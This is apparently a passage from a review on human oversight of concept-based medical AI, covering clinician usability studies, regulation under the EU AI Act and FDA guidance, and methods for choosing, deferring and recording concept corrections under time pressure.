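In *From Insights to Interface*, Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025) asked five eye doctors at a German clinic to try an early mock-up of an aid for reading retinal scans. The doctors had 1 to 22 years of experience, and all had some familiarity with AI. They could accept or reject suggested text and adjust measurements such as lesion size. They gave the mock-up an average score of 82.5 on the System Usability Scale, which counts as excellent, with individual scores from 72.5 to 90.

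The AI's suggestions were simulated, so the study could not test whether the doctors' edits improved accuracy. Arun and colleagues report a strong preference for outputs that doctors can edit. They compared several pairs of designs side by side, but no pair included both an editable output and a fixed one. The reported preference is therefore based on what five people said while using the mock-up. Like the praise for the sepsis prototype, their comments are weak evidence of better decisions.

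The comments are more useful for showing what stops doctors from checking a model's work. One doctor wanted a marker showing exactly where the software had measured fluid, and another said that "just numbers without context are hard to verify". A third asked what a blue box on the scan marked. Residents valued the marks as a way to learn, while senior doctors wanted less repetition and tended to ignore suggestions that added nothing new. One doctor wanted a way to explain in one line why she disagreed.

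### Five requirements

These studies suggest that the findings should be named in terms the person checking them already uses. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, but only eight used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. Dermoscopy also has two competing vocabularies, one descriptive and one metaphorical, and Chanda and colleagues warn that choosing either may put off users of the other.

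Their own list contains a good and a bad example. "Pigmentation extends beyond the area of the scar" applies only to lesions that have come back after surgery, and it counts towards melanoma. It is a better concept than "scar", which in the skin classifier described earlier pushed the prediction towards benign even for cancers that had returned. "Melanoma simulator" means a mole that looks like a melanoma. Checking for it in an image requires first deciding that the lesion is a mole, so it is a diagnosis listed as a finding. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used it for most moles, and it became the software's most common explanation for them. Many participants disagreed with that explanation.

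A shared vocabulary does not guarantee that people will pick the same words from it. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of findings as

2 × findings in both sets / total findings in the two sets added together,

so two people who each pick two findings and share one score 0.5. Pairs of clinicians looking at the same image averaged 0.28, and clinicians and the software averaged 0.27. Some of a user's corrections will therefore reflect ordinary differences of opinion. The dermatologists who labelled the training images also knew each diagnosis, which may have led them to see findings that fitted it.

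The evidence for a finding should be visible in the image. Dermatologists who advised on the 2024 study rejected the usual coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion and forced them to keep switching back to the original picture. The researchers used thin outlines instead. Outlines help users check the findings a model reports, but users have to search for missed findings themselves, and outlines elsewhere in the image may draw their attention away.

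Checking also has to fit the time available. Chanda and colleagues told participants to allow up to 30 minutes, or about two minutes per image, for the first round, in which they named and outlined every finding themselves. The second round, with the AI's diagnosis and no outlining, was to take 10 to 12 minutes, or less than 50 seconds per image. Reading an explanation is much quicker: in the eye-tracking study, it added two or three fixations of about a third of a second each. A busy clinic can probably ask its staff to read a few findings and change the wrong ones, but not to describe each lesion from scratch.

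Users need to know the model's limits, including how well it works on patients like theirs. The newer melanoma software had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from the clinics that supplied its training data, but only 76.9% on images from another clinic. A new hospital should expect accuracy closer to the second figure until it has measured its own. The software also chooses only between melanoma and mole, so it will give one of those answers for any other skin disease. Telling users that evidence is weak may not be enough, since the warning had no effect on trust in the 2024 study. The traffic lights in the earlier trial with ChatGPT's advice seemed to work better, perhaps because a colour is harder to overlook than a change from "strong" to "weak" in a line of text.

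Finally, the record should show who changed what. Arun and colleagues designed their database to store the AI's outputs separately from the clinicians' changes, so a later reader can see what the software reported. For a concept model, the record would need the model's original value, the user's name and new value, the time, and the diagnosis before and after the change. Without the original values, a hospital could not tell whether its staff were correcting errors or introducing them.

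It may also help to record how sure users are of their corrections. In *An AI Act-Driven Design for Detecting Brain Tumors through Reconfiguration*, Curci and Esposito propose a tool that would ask doctors how confident they are whenever they disagree with it, because their corrections can be wrong, and would learn more from confident corrections than from hesitant ones. They have not yet tested this with users. They report that their model is 99% accurate, so by the break-even rule even a few wrong corrections could outweigh the right ones. Giving confident corrections more weight would solve this only if doctors are right much more often when they feel sure.

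### Do explanations only make people more confident?

One could object that explanations persuade people without helping them notice mistakes, and the 2024 melanoma study gives this some support. Confidence and trust rose, but accuracy barely changed. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by almost 5 percentage points, though this increase was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the explanations could have made people slightly better at rejecting wrong advice or considerably worse.

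Confirmation bias is a plausible mechanism. Chanda and colleagues describe how a doctor may search a highlighted area for something suspicious, find it, and assume that the software based its diagnosis on the same thing. They developed their software partly to avoid this bias. Unlike a highlighted area alone, the explanation "white lines here" can be false, so a doctor who sees no white lines has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

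This is the best reply to the objection, and one experiment supports it. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw the model's concepts rejected more of its wrong answers than people who saw only its prediction. But dermoscopic findings are harder to recognise than a request to open an attachment, which most people can identify, and the melanoma studies found no similar effect when the software was wrong.

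Letting users correct a finding might strengthen the reply, because a user has to decide whether the finding is there before she changes it. But she can also leave everything unchanged, as many participants did in the studies of concept correction. Naming the findings makes it possible to catch errors, but whether people do so depends on the user, the finding and the time available. To measure this, developers can report how much wrong advice users accept with and without the findings on screen, and compare users' confidence in their right and wrong answers. If showing the findings raises confidence equally in both, it has made users surer without making them better at telling which of their answers are right.

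### What European and US rules assume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, requires a design that lets people intervene or override the system, according to Curci and Esposito's summary. An ordinary override seems to meet that requirement, so developers need not let users correct individual findings. Under the article as adopted in 2024, the people responsible for oversight should also understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that this awareness may not protect them much.

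These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postpones the deadline for products including medical devices. The new deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to a European Parliament summary. A hospital that buys a diagnostic aid before August 2028 can't assume that the developer has designed it to meet Article 14.

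The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out when software needs no regulation as a medical device because a clinician can check its reasoning. Software must meet four conditions to be exempt, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about patients or from sources such as guidelines, it must support a professional's decision without replacing her judgment, and it must let her independently review the basis for its recommendations.

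A concept model that reads images fails the first condition, however easy its findings are to check or correct. The guidance gives the example of software that takes a radiologist's own findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but it does regulate the software if it also analyses the image to produce the findings. The concept model's label predictor might therefore escape regulation if people supplied all the findings, it followed accepted guidelines and it met the other conditions. Adding the concept encoder would make the whole function subject to the device rules.

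Under the FDA's fourth condition, the person checking a recommendation must be able to understand the information behind it. The software should alert her to missing or unexpected data and put the most important information first to avoid overloading her. But software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the condition, because she is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, which agrees with most of the experiments on time pressure described earlier.

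The boundary between urgent and ordinary decisions is less clear. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA had left open when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples in the later version help a little. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid device regulation, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. None of the examples covers a family doctor who has ten minutes per patient and is examining a mole that could wait a week for a specialist. Her decision isn't medically urgent, but she may have no more time to check the findings than a doctor in an emergency department.

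## Which concepts should a hurried user be asked to check?

Software should ask a hurried user about only a few concepts per case. It should choose concepts that the model may have wrong, that would change the decision if their values changed, and that the user is more likely than the model to get right. In simulations with bird photographs, choosing concepts by the model's uncertainty fixed far more errors than choosing at random. But most of these simulations assumed that the user's corrections were always right, and the concepts a model is unsure about are often hard for people to see too.

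Checking all 48 of SkinCon's concepts at ten seconds each would take eight minutes per picture. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the need for experts to check a large set of concepts as an obstacle to using such models in practice.

### Different rules pick different concepts

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing which concepts to check. Each rule gives every concept a score, and the user checks the highest-scoring concepts first. The baseline is a random order. The uncertainty rule starts with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

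Two other rules look at a concept's influence on the diagnosis. One multiplies the concept's predicted value by how strongly the output responds to it. The other estimates how far the diagnosis would move if the user supplied the true value. For a concept that the encoder thinks is present with probability p, a simple version is

expected change = p × |risk if present − risk now| + (1 − p) × |risk if absent − risk now|.

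Shin and colleagues measure the change as a distance between probability distributions instead of in percentage points, but both measures rank the concepts in the same order in the earlier skin example. The encoder returned 0.9 for the atypical network, 0.35 for the veil and 0.48 for the streaks, which round to 1, 0 and 0. The risk was 27%, and the clinic refers patients at 50%.

| Rule | Network | Veil | Streaks | First question |
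|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (distance from 0.5, smallest first) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Streaks |
| Contribution (raw value × weight) | 1.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 | Network |
| Expected change in risk (percentage points) | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.7 | Veil |
| Chance that the answer changes the referral | 0% | 35% | 0% | Veil |

The uncertainty rule selects the streaks, which is not useful here because adding them alone leaves the risk at 45%, below the threshold, while adding the veil alone raises it to 62%. The contribution rule selects the network because it gives priority to findings the model has already marked as present. It is therefore poor at catching findings the model missed, which hurried people are also likely to overlook.

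The last row of the table adds a rule to those that Shin and colleagues tested. It counts only answers that would change what happens to the patient, so it also shows when to stop asking. If the user says there is no veil, the risk can't exceed 45% whatever the other two values are, and the software can stop. If she says there is a veil, the network becomes worth checking, because without it the risk would fall to 18%. With these weights, a patient needs a referral only if both the network and the veil are present. The streaks never change that decision, although they are the concept the encoder predicts with the least confidence.

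This shortcut works only when the clinic has a fixed threshold. If the clinic also used the risk to decide how soon to see the patient, the difference between 62% and 79% could matter, and it would be worth asking the user about the streaks.

### How much better than random?

To halve the model's error on bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 of 112 concepts in random order, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. This 72% reduction probably overstates how much work the uncertainty rule saves a person. Many of the concepts are alternatives, such as different colours for the same wing, and a person who reports a brown wing has answered for all of them. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of related concepts, halving the error took 11 of 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule, a reduction of 36%.

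The gains were smaller on SkinCon, the only medical dataset they used. The expected-change rule did best there, but its lead over random order was modest. Correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%, whereas on the bird dataset it left none. For SkinCon models whose label predictor was trained on predicted concept values, corrections raised the error under every rule.

Saving questions for the difficult cases also helps. With the same total number of corrections, Shin and colleagues reduced error more when they could divide the corrections unevenly across a batch of images than when every image got the same number. A radiologist with a list of stored scans could work this way. In an emergency department, where patients arrive one at a time, the software could ask a question only when the expected gain exceeds a threshold.

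All of these rules except random order depend on the model's own scores, which can be wrong even when they are near 0 or 1. Park and colleagues trained models on deliberately faulty labels and found that uncertainty reliably identifies the concepts most damaged by the faults, but their main tests flipped labels at random. If annotators keep missing the same finding, as they probably did with redness on dark skin, the model may give it a score near 0 in those cases, and a rule based on uncertainty would not select it for checking. The expected-change rule has the same weakness because it weights each possible answer by the encoder's probability. A clinic could look for such errors by having a specialist check a few randomly chosen concepts each week.

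### What does a question cost?

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and influence with the cost of asking. Their method gives each concept i the score

scoreᵢ = α × uncertaintyᵢ + β × influenceᵢ − γ × costᵢ,

where influence is the expected change in the model's confidence in its current answer. They rescale uncertainty and influence to run from 0 to 1, and choose the weights α, β and γ by trying them on a separate set of labelled cases. The software asks about the highest-scoring concept, enters the answer, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has used up a fixed budget. Because the scores depend on the encoder's probabilities, Chauhan and colleagues first adjust those probabilities so that, for example, about 35% of findings scored at 0.35 are really present.

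For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and gave each concept a cost of 1 if it was very easy, 3 if it was moderately difficult and 10 if it was very difficult. They thought non-experts could easily recognise a fracture or a support device, but that it took a nurse or doctor to recognise an enlarged heart and a radiologist to recognise other findings. They assigned costs at random for the bird and knee images. On all three datasets, taking cost into account gave better results than ignoring it, for the same total cost.

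Even when every concept took equal effort to check, the method did better than a fixed order like the one Koh and colleagues used on the knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 5–10% after five questions, while the results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. A more complex method, which learned by trial and error when to ask for a concept, did slightly better on the knee X-rays, but only after the first few questions, and a hurried user may stop before then.

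Dividing a check's expected gain by the time it takes can rank checks differently from subtracting a penalty for that time. Suppose checking for a veil takes 15 seconds and checking for streaks takes 5. The expected change in risk per second is then 0.8 points for the veil and 1.7 for the streaks, so a rule based on gain per second would start with the streaks. If each second instead counts as a loss of 0.2 points, the veil scores 9.4 and the streaks 7.7, so the veil comes first. Gain per second is a natural measure for someone with exactly one minute, but it favours quick questions even when the answers don't matter. Measuring gain as the chance of changing the referral avoids the problem here, because checking for streaks then has zero gain under either rule.

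Setting the cost term to 10 for a difficult concept also assumes that someone in the clinic can judge it. A night-shift nurse checking a finding that needs a radiologist may take no longer than on an easy one, but she is more likely to be wrong. The cost term doesn't include that risk.

### Questions about things nobody can see

Two bird photographs in Chauhan and colleagues' paper illustrate the problem. The fixed order selected features such as the shape of the bill, which the model could mostly work out from the picture. Their method selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. These choices are sensible if someone knows the answers, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't see these features either.

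The simulation could still supply an answer because researchers usually give every picture of a species in the bird dataset the same concept values, chosen by majority vote within that species, as Shin and colleagues explain. It therefore had a tail colour even for photographs that did not show the tail. Each answer also carried information about the species, which the model was trying to predict. The drop from 43 corrections to 12 depends partly on answers that a real user could not have given.

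Clinicians can sometimes check a concept more easily than people looking at bird photographs, because they have the patient in front of them. A family doctor who can't tell whether a haze is glare can wipe the lens and take another picture. With a stored X-ray or a photograph sent from another clinic, the most uncertain concept may be one that nobody can resolve.

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) addresses this by choosing concepts according to the corrector's confidence as well as uncertainty and influence. The study had no live correctors, so it used ratings from the people who had labelled the bird images, on a scale from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely visible"). Accuracy rose most when the choice of concept took these ratings into account. In a clinic, nobody will have rated the image in advance, so the software would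 have to predict what the user can see or let her skip the question.

A hurried nurse who can't tell whether there is a veil should skip the question and leave the model's value in place, rather than enter "absent". In the bird data, researchers often enter 0, or "absent", when a feature isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on images for which the model already had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Entering zeros for features that annotators could not judge raised the error to more than seven times its original level.

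Even a clear view may not help with an unusual case. Most black terns have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues point out that after the majority vote, the model may identify a white one correctly only if the user enters "black". A user who accurately enters "white" would then make the prediction worse. The same could happen with a patient whose disease looks atypical, if developers also set medical labels by majority vote.

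### Asking only when the user is likely to do better

In deferral, the model passes a concept or a diagnosis to a person instead of predicting it. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a model that learns when to defer, without assuming that the person is always right.

Their method starts with a loss that adds up penalties for every concept and for the final label. If the model answers by itself, the penalty is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If it asks the user, the penalty is a fixed amount λ, plus 1 if her answer is wrong. With λ = 0.1, asking ten questions adds the same penalty as one wrong answer.

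The best rule follows from comparing the two expected penalties. Let m be the chance that the model is wrong about a finding in this case, and e the chance that the user is. Not asking has an expected penalty of m, and asking has an expected penalty of λ + e. The software should therefore ask only if

m > e + λ.

In the skin example, the encoder gives the veil a probability of 0.35 and marks it absent. If that probability is accurate, m is 0.35. Asking a user who errs 20% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.30, so it is worthwhile. If the user errs 30% of the time, the penalty is 0.40, and the software should keep its own answer.

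| Finding | Model's chance of error | Ask a user who errs 20% of the time? | Ask a user who errs 30% of the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.10 | No | No |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| Irregular streaks | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row reveals a flaw. The rule would ask both users about the streaks, even though the answer can't change the referral, because the loss counts every wrong finding equally. The earlier formula for when a check is worth the time avoids this. There, B was the value of one more correct finding and c the cost of the time for a check. If e is the user's chance of ending up with the wrong value after checking, that formula becomes

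(m − e) × B > c.

This is the deferral rule with λ replaced by c / B. The software would never ask about the streaks, because their B is zero. It would ask about a finding with a large B even if the user had only a small advantage over the model.

### What happened when the model deferred

The loss can't be minimised directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a substitute that a neural network can learn from. The network can output "ask" as well as "present" or "absent". Training rewards it for giving the right answer and for choosing "ask" on images where the user's recorded answer was right. They prove that minimising the substitute leads to the same best rule as minimising the original loss. The proof requires training each concept predictor and the label predictor separately, which lowers accuracy somewhat but avoids leakage.

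In the preprint's experiments on artificial data with a perfect expert, the model passed every final answer to the expert when λ was well below 0.05. The rule implies this, since an expert who never errs is worth asking whenever there is almost no penalty for asking. At λ = 0.05 the model gave about 30% of the final answers itself, and at λ = 0.15 about 83%. The preprint's abstract says that good performance comes "at the cost of deferring more to humans", while the abstract of the NeurIPS version says that the models defer "only when needed". How often they defer depends mainly on the λ that the developer chooses.

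Deferring the final answer to a person helped when the concepts were not enough to determine it. In a test with small pictures of animals and vehicles, the 16 concepts did not distinguish cats from deer. When there was no penalty for asking people, they and the model together classified 98.4% of pictures correctly, although the model gave 82% of the final answers. When the penalty was high, accuracy fell to 82.9%, the level of an ordinary concept model. A melanoma model could also defer the final answer for the mole that bled.

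The most relevant test for non-specialists used bird photographs. Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers about the concepts, based on how sure the original annotators had been. Once there was a noticeable penalty for asking questions, a model that could defer concepts to a person named the species no more accurately than one that could defer only the species. Accuracy on the concepts levelled off at about 95%. The researchers conclude that deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong has no advantage.

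That conclusion may be too broad. The simulated people made mistakes about concepts but never about the species, and at λ = 0.1 the model deferred about a quarter of the species decisions to them. More accurate concepts could therefore do little to improve the final answers. In most of the clinics discussed here, by contrast, staff can recognise some findings but can't make the diagnosis. The test still agrees with the break-even rule derived earlier, since a fallible user can do little to improve a model that is right on 95% of concepts.

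For one sparrow, the model selected only 5 of 112 concepts to ask about, and the answers corrected the predicted species. But grass partly hid the bird's underparts and its back was barely visible, so these questions were hard for people as well, and the simulated answers were not always right.

### The user's errors have to come from somewhere

To train such a model, developers need to know how the user would label concepts in the training images. A nurse who labelled ten concepts on each of 1,000 images, at ten seconds per concept, would need about 28 hours, and the result would apply only to her. Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert, so a clinic with changing staff would have to repeat the labelling or use an average that fits nobody well.

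People may also make more errors in a hurry than they did when they labeled the training images without time pressure. Suppose the nurse misjudges the veil 20% of the time when she labels images at leisure and 30% of the time on a busy shift. A system that learned from her unhurried labels would ask her about the veil during the shift, even though it would make fewer errors by keeping its own prediction. Developers who want to use deferral under time pressure should therefore collect the labels under similar pressure.

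A simpler approach is to estimate each person's error rate for each concept from a few dozen test images and use it in the rule. This would not account for whether an image is clear or blurred, but it could show that a particular nurse should be asked about diameter and not about irregular borders.

*DeCoDe* (2025) also takes account of fallible users. It uses concepts to decide whether to rely on the model, the person or both. It warns that many deferral methods treat people as a safe fallback, although people's performance varies with their expertise and familiarity with the task. In an understaffed clinic, asking a nurse to decide because the model is unsure could make the result worse.

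### Groups of concepts and small decision trees

Rules that assess one concept at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the encoder marks all three skin findings as absent, which gives a risk of 5%. Marking only the network as present raises the risk to 27%, only the veil to 18%, and only the streaks to 10%. No single correction would lead to a referral, so under a rule based on the referral, the user would not be asked to check anything. But if the network and the veil are both present, the risk is 62%.

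Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a method that selects concepts in groups. They designed it for high-pressure settings where the user lacks full expertise, which they say earlier work on corrections had ignored. They first train a set of small decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the concepts and adds an amount to the score of each possible diagnosis.

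For a new case, the software follows the branch in each tree that matches the predicted concepts. It then ranks these branches by how unevenly they affect the possible diagnoses, because a branch that adds the same amount to every diagnosis can't change which one comes out on top. The user checks the concepts on the highest-ranked branch, which has at most three. In the skin example, one tree would be enough for the referral. It would test for an atypical network and, if there is one, for a veil, so the user would never be asked to look for streaks.

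Before any correction, the trees were right on 75.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 79.8% for the original model, whose label predictor was a weighted sum. After perfect correction of three concept groups, the trees were more accurate. When the backgrounds differed from those in training, they were more accurate after one group. A group can contain three concepts, so correcting three groups may take nine checks. Part of the trees' lead also came from the form of the corrections, which were plain yes or no for the trees but unusually high or low scores for the original model.

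Shen and colleagues also tested the method on news articles and restaurant reviews. Three doctoral students in statistics or computer science labelled the concepts for a small number of texts that the model had misclassified. Choosing concepts with the trees took fewer rounds of correction to reach the right answer than choosing them at random, while ranking them by the weighted sum did worse than random. In one review, the model had predicted five stars instead of four because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees selected that concept along with two others, and the correction fixed the rating.

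Every text in this test started with a wrong prediction, so no correction could turn a right prediction into a wrong one. The students were also not in a hurry. The method suits hurried users in principle, because it gives them a short list of concepts to check, but it doesn't account for whether they can judge those concepts.

### Getting more out of each correction

If a user has time for only one or two answers, developers can try to make each answer improve the prediction more. One option is to include corrections in the model's training. A simple version, used for the concept embedding model described earlier, is to correct some concepts at random during training. Pugnana and colleagues mention later work by Espinosa Zarlenga and others that trains the model both to respond better to corrections and to select the next concept for the user to check.

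A model trained only with perfect corrections will learn to trust every correction completely. To prepare it for real users, developers could include wrong corrections at a realistic rate. Take the veil again, with a predicted probability of 0.35, and a user who errs 20% of the time whether or not a veil is there. If she says that it is present and her errors are independent of the model's, the probability becomes

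(0.35 × 0.8) / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2) = 0.68.

For a user who errs 30% of the time, the value becomes 0.56. Ordinary concept correction would set it to 1 in both cases. Using the lower values would limit the damage from mistakes, but it would also weaken correct answers. A clinician who is certain of what she sees may resent having her answer weakened.

A second option is to use a correction to update related concepts. Pugnana and colleagues cite three projects that do this by learning how concepts occur together. Suppose that in the training data, 70% of lesions with a veil also have streaks, compared with 36% of those without. When the user reports a veil, the software can raise the probability of streaks from 0.48 to 0.70 without asking about them. It then rounds streaks to present, and the risk rises from 27% to 79%, instead of the 62% it would reach if only the veil were corrected.

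Mistakes spread in the same way. If the haze was glare from the lens, the user has added two false findings with one click and pushed the predicted risk further from the truth. The method is safest where one value logically determines another. A wing that is entirely brown can't be entirely black, so one answer can fill in the rest of the group.

The third option is to save corrections. Steinmann and others, in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2024), argue that discarding a correction after one use wastes information about where the model goes wrong. They reuse past corrections to fix the same mistake in other images. They also cite evidence that people lose focus when a system keeps asking for feedback, a particular concern on a busy shift.

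Who should make or review a correction depends on whether the software will reuse it for other patients. If a hurried user wrongly marks a veil as present in one photograph, one patient may get an unnecessary referral. If the software applies her correction to twenty similar photographs, it could repeat the mistake twenty times. A specialist who spends five minutes reviewing the correction before it is reused protects all twenty patients. A clinic could apply each correction immediately to the current patient but reuse it only after a specialist has approved it.

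### Who answered the questions?

None of the five studies that tested ways of choosing or deferring concepts had clinicians answer the questions. Most used a program that looked up the answers.

| Study | Data | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Birds, SkinCon, artificial data | Dataset labels, entered by a program |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Birds, chest X-rays, knee X-rays | Dataset labels, entered by a program |
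| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | Birds | Dataset labels, with visibility ratings as a measure of confidence; one test added wrong answers |
| Pugnana and colleagues | Artificial data, animals and vehicles, birds | Simulated answers, some of them wrong, and recorded human labels for the animals and vehicles |
| Shen and colleagues | Birds, news articles, restaurant reviews | Dataset labels for the birds; three doctoral students for the texts |

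Chauhan and colleagues say that testing with people was beyond the scope of their work, and that psychological factors could affect the results. For example, a question may influence the user's answer. If the software asks her about the veil, she may conclude that the model has probably missed one and see a veil that isn't there, which would raise her error rate on the concepts the software selects. She may also assume that the findings it didn't ask about are correct, which would leave the model's most confident mistakes unchecked.

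A short list still makes sense because the fallible expert in the robot test helped most when she could correct only one concept per case. A trial with real users could compare three groups working to the same deadline: one that chooses which concepts to check, one that answers a single question selected by uncertainty, and one that answers a single question selected by its effect on the decision.

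## How should the correction screen and workflow be built?

A correction screen for a hurried user should ask about one or two concepts, offer the answers "present", "absent" and "cannot tell", and keep the model's original values so the user can restore them. Much of this advice is based on simulations and on how the models work, because few studies have compared different correction screens in tests with clinicians. Trial results conflict on whether a doctor should answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion.

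### How many concepts, and which controls?

Every concept on the screen takes time to read, and the fallible expert in the robot test helped most when she could correct only one. A screen can save more time by not prompting the expert on easy cases. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray system by requesting help only when its two most likely diagnoses were less than 30 percentage points apart. The drawback is that this rule never prompts the expert to correct a confident mistake.

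A short list probably doesn't overwhelm doctors. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which physicians saw two, three or four suitable treatment options. Those with several options were more likely to move away from the existing plan. A 1995 study had found the opposite, that extra options made doctors more likely to keep it. Choosing a treatment is different from checking an image, so this is only indirect evidence about concepts.

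Arun and colleagues had their five eye doctors compare pairs of design options. Four preferred buttons to a drop-down list for choosing a diagnosis, and three preferred changing a number with arrows to typing it. Four wanted the AI's suggestions below their own notes, not mixed into them. All five preferred factual wording to questions, which counts against prompts such as "Is there a veil?" With five people, most of these splits could be due to chance.

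Furby and colleagues used sliders and Bogani and colleagues used switches, but neither team compared the two. A slider suits a measurement such as lesion size. A switch works well for a concept that is either present or absent, because it takes one click and allows no ambiguous values in between, but it forces an unsure user to choose "present" or "absent".

### What should "cannot tell" do?

A feature that nobody can judge should not be recorded as "absent". Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that entering 0 for such features raised the error more than sevenfold, even though the model already had every concept right. For example, black terns have black wings, so entering 0 when the wings are out of view incorrectly records them as not black.

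Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people enter a probability instead. They recruited 89 people online, and each described two birds using 28 groups of features, such as wing colour and beak shape. Participants picked the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. Most judged their own certainty reasonably well, but on average they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and many rounded to 0 or 100.

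Concept models handled these answers poorly, and some answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The photographs were harder than average because Collins and colleagues had chosen many that the models got wrong. In their simulations, training a model on uncertain concept labels helped it handle uncertain corrections, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

Words are quicker to enter than probabilities but harder to interpret. The people who first labelled the bird photographs could mark an answer as "probably" right. When Collins and colleagues converted "probably" to different probabilities, the accuracy after corrections changed, sometimes dramatically. It was also unclear which options the doubt applied to, since someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded. Asking for probabilities removes both problems, but Collins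 and colleagues say it takes substantially more time.

Later work allows a simpler answer. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, keep the encoder's probability for any concept that nobody has confirmed. They compute the risk for every possible combination of present and absent concepts and average the results, weighting each by its probability:

risk = Σ over combinations c of f(c) × P(c).

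With ten concepts, this means 1,024 quick calculations. With 48, there would be too many combinations to calculate, so the software would average over a random sample of them.

In the invented skin example, the melanoma risk is 44% when the software averages over the eight possible combinations of the three findings, and 27% when it rounds each value first. If the user then answers "cannot tell" about the veil, the result depends on what value the software enters for it.

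| Value entered for the veil | Melanoma risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 33% |
| 0.35 (the model's estimate) | 44% |
| 0.5 (even odds) | 49% |
| 1 (present) | 66% |

A user who can't tell has added no information, so the risk should stay at 44%. Entering 0.5 raises it to within one percentage point of the referral threshold, even though 0.5 looks neutral.

Keeping the model's estimate works only if it reflects actual uncertainty. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) explains that a 2023 design, *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represents each concept so that its uncertainty carries through to the diagnosis. But in images shown in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), this design often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear.

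Skirzyński and colleagues found another weakness in the same design. A correction replaces the image-based description of a concept with a learned one for "present" or "absent". When the encoder can't recognise the concept, the two learned descriptions are nearly identical, so a user's correct answer has almost no effect where correction is most needed.

Developers can also account for uncertainty before anyone uses the model. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the uncertainty of labels supplied by a language model and uses it in training. This may give the software better-calibrated estimates to fall back on, but it does not address a clinician's own uncertainty.

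The screen could also replace a single "cannot tell" button with two, "not visible" and "not sure", without adding clicks. If glare hides the lesion, even an expert can't answer, and the software should prompt the user for another photograph. If the view is clear but the user doesn't know what a veil looks like, a colleague may be able to answer.

### Should the user answer before seeing the model's value?

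Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting advice. They include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and asking for the user's own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, though users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who saw the advice before giving their own answer worked faster but accepted more wrong advice.

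The order seems to affect doctors too. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, both groups deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, and physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came with it. The account gives no figures. Greater deference lowers accuracy only when the advice is worse than the doctor's own judgement.

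The clearest test of whether answering before seeing the AI's answer protects people from wrong advice found no protection. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

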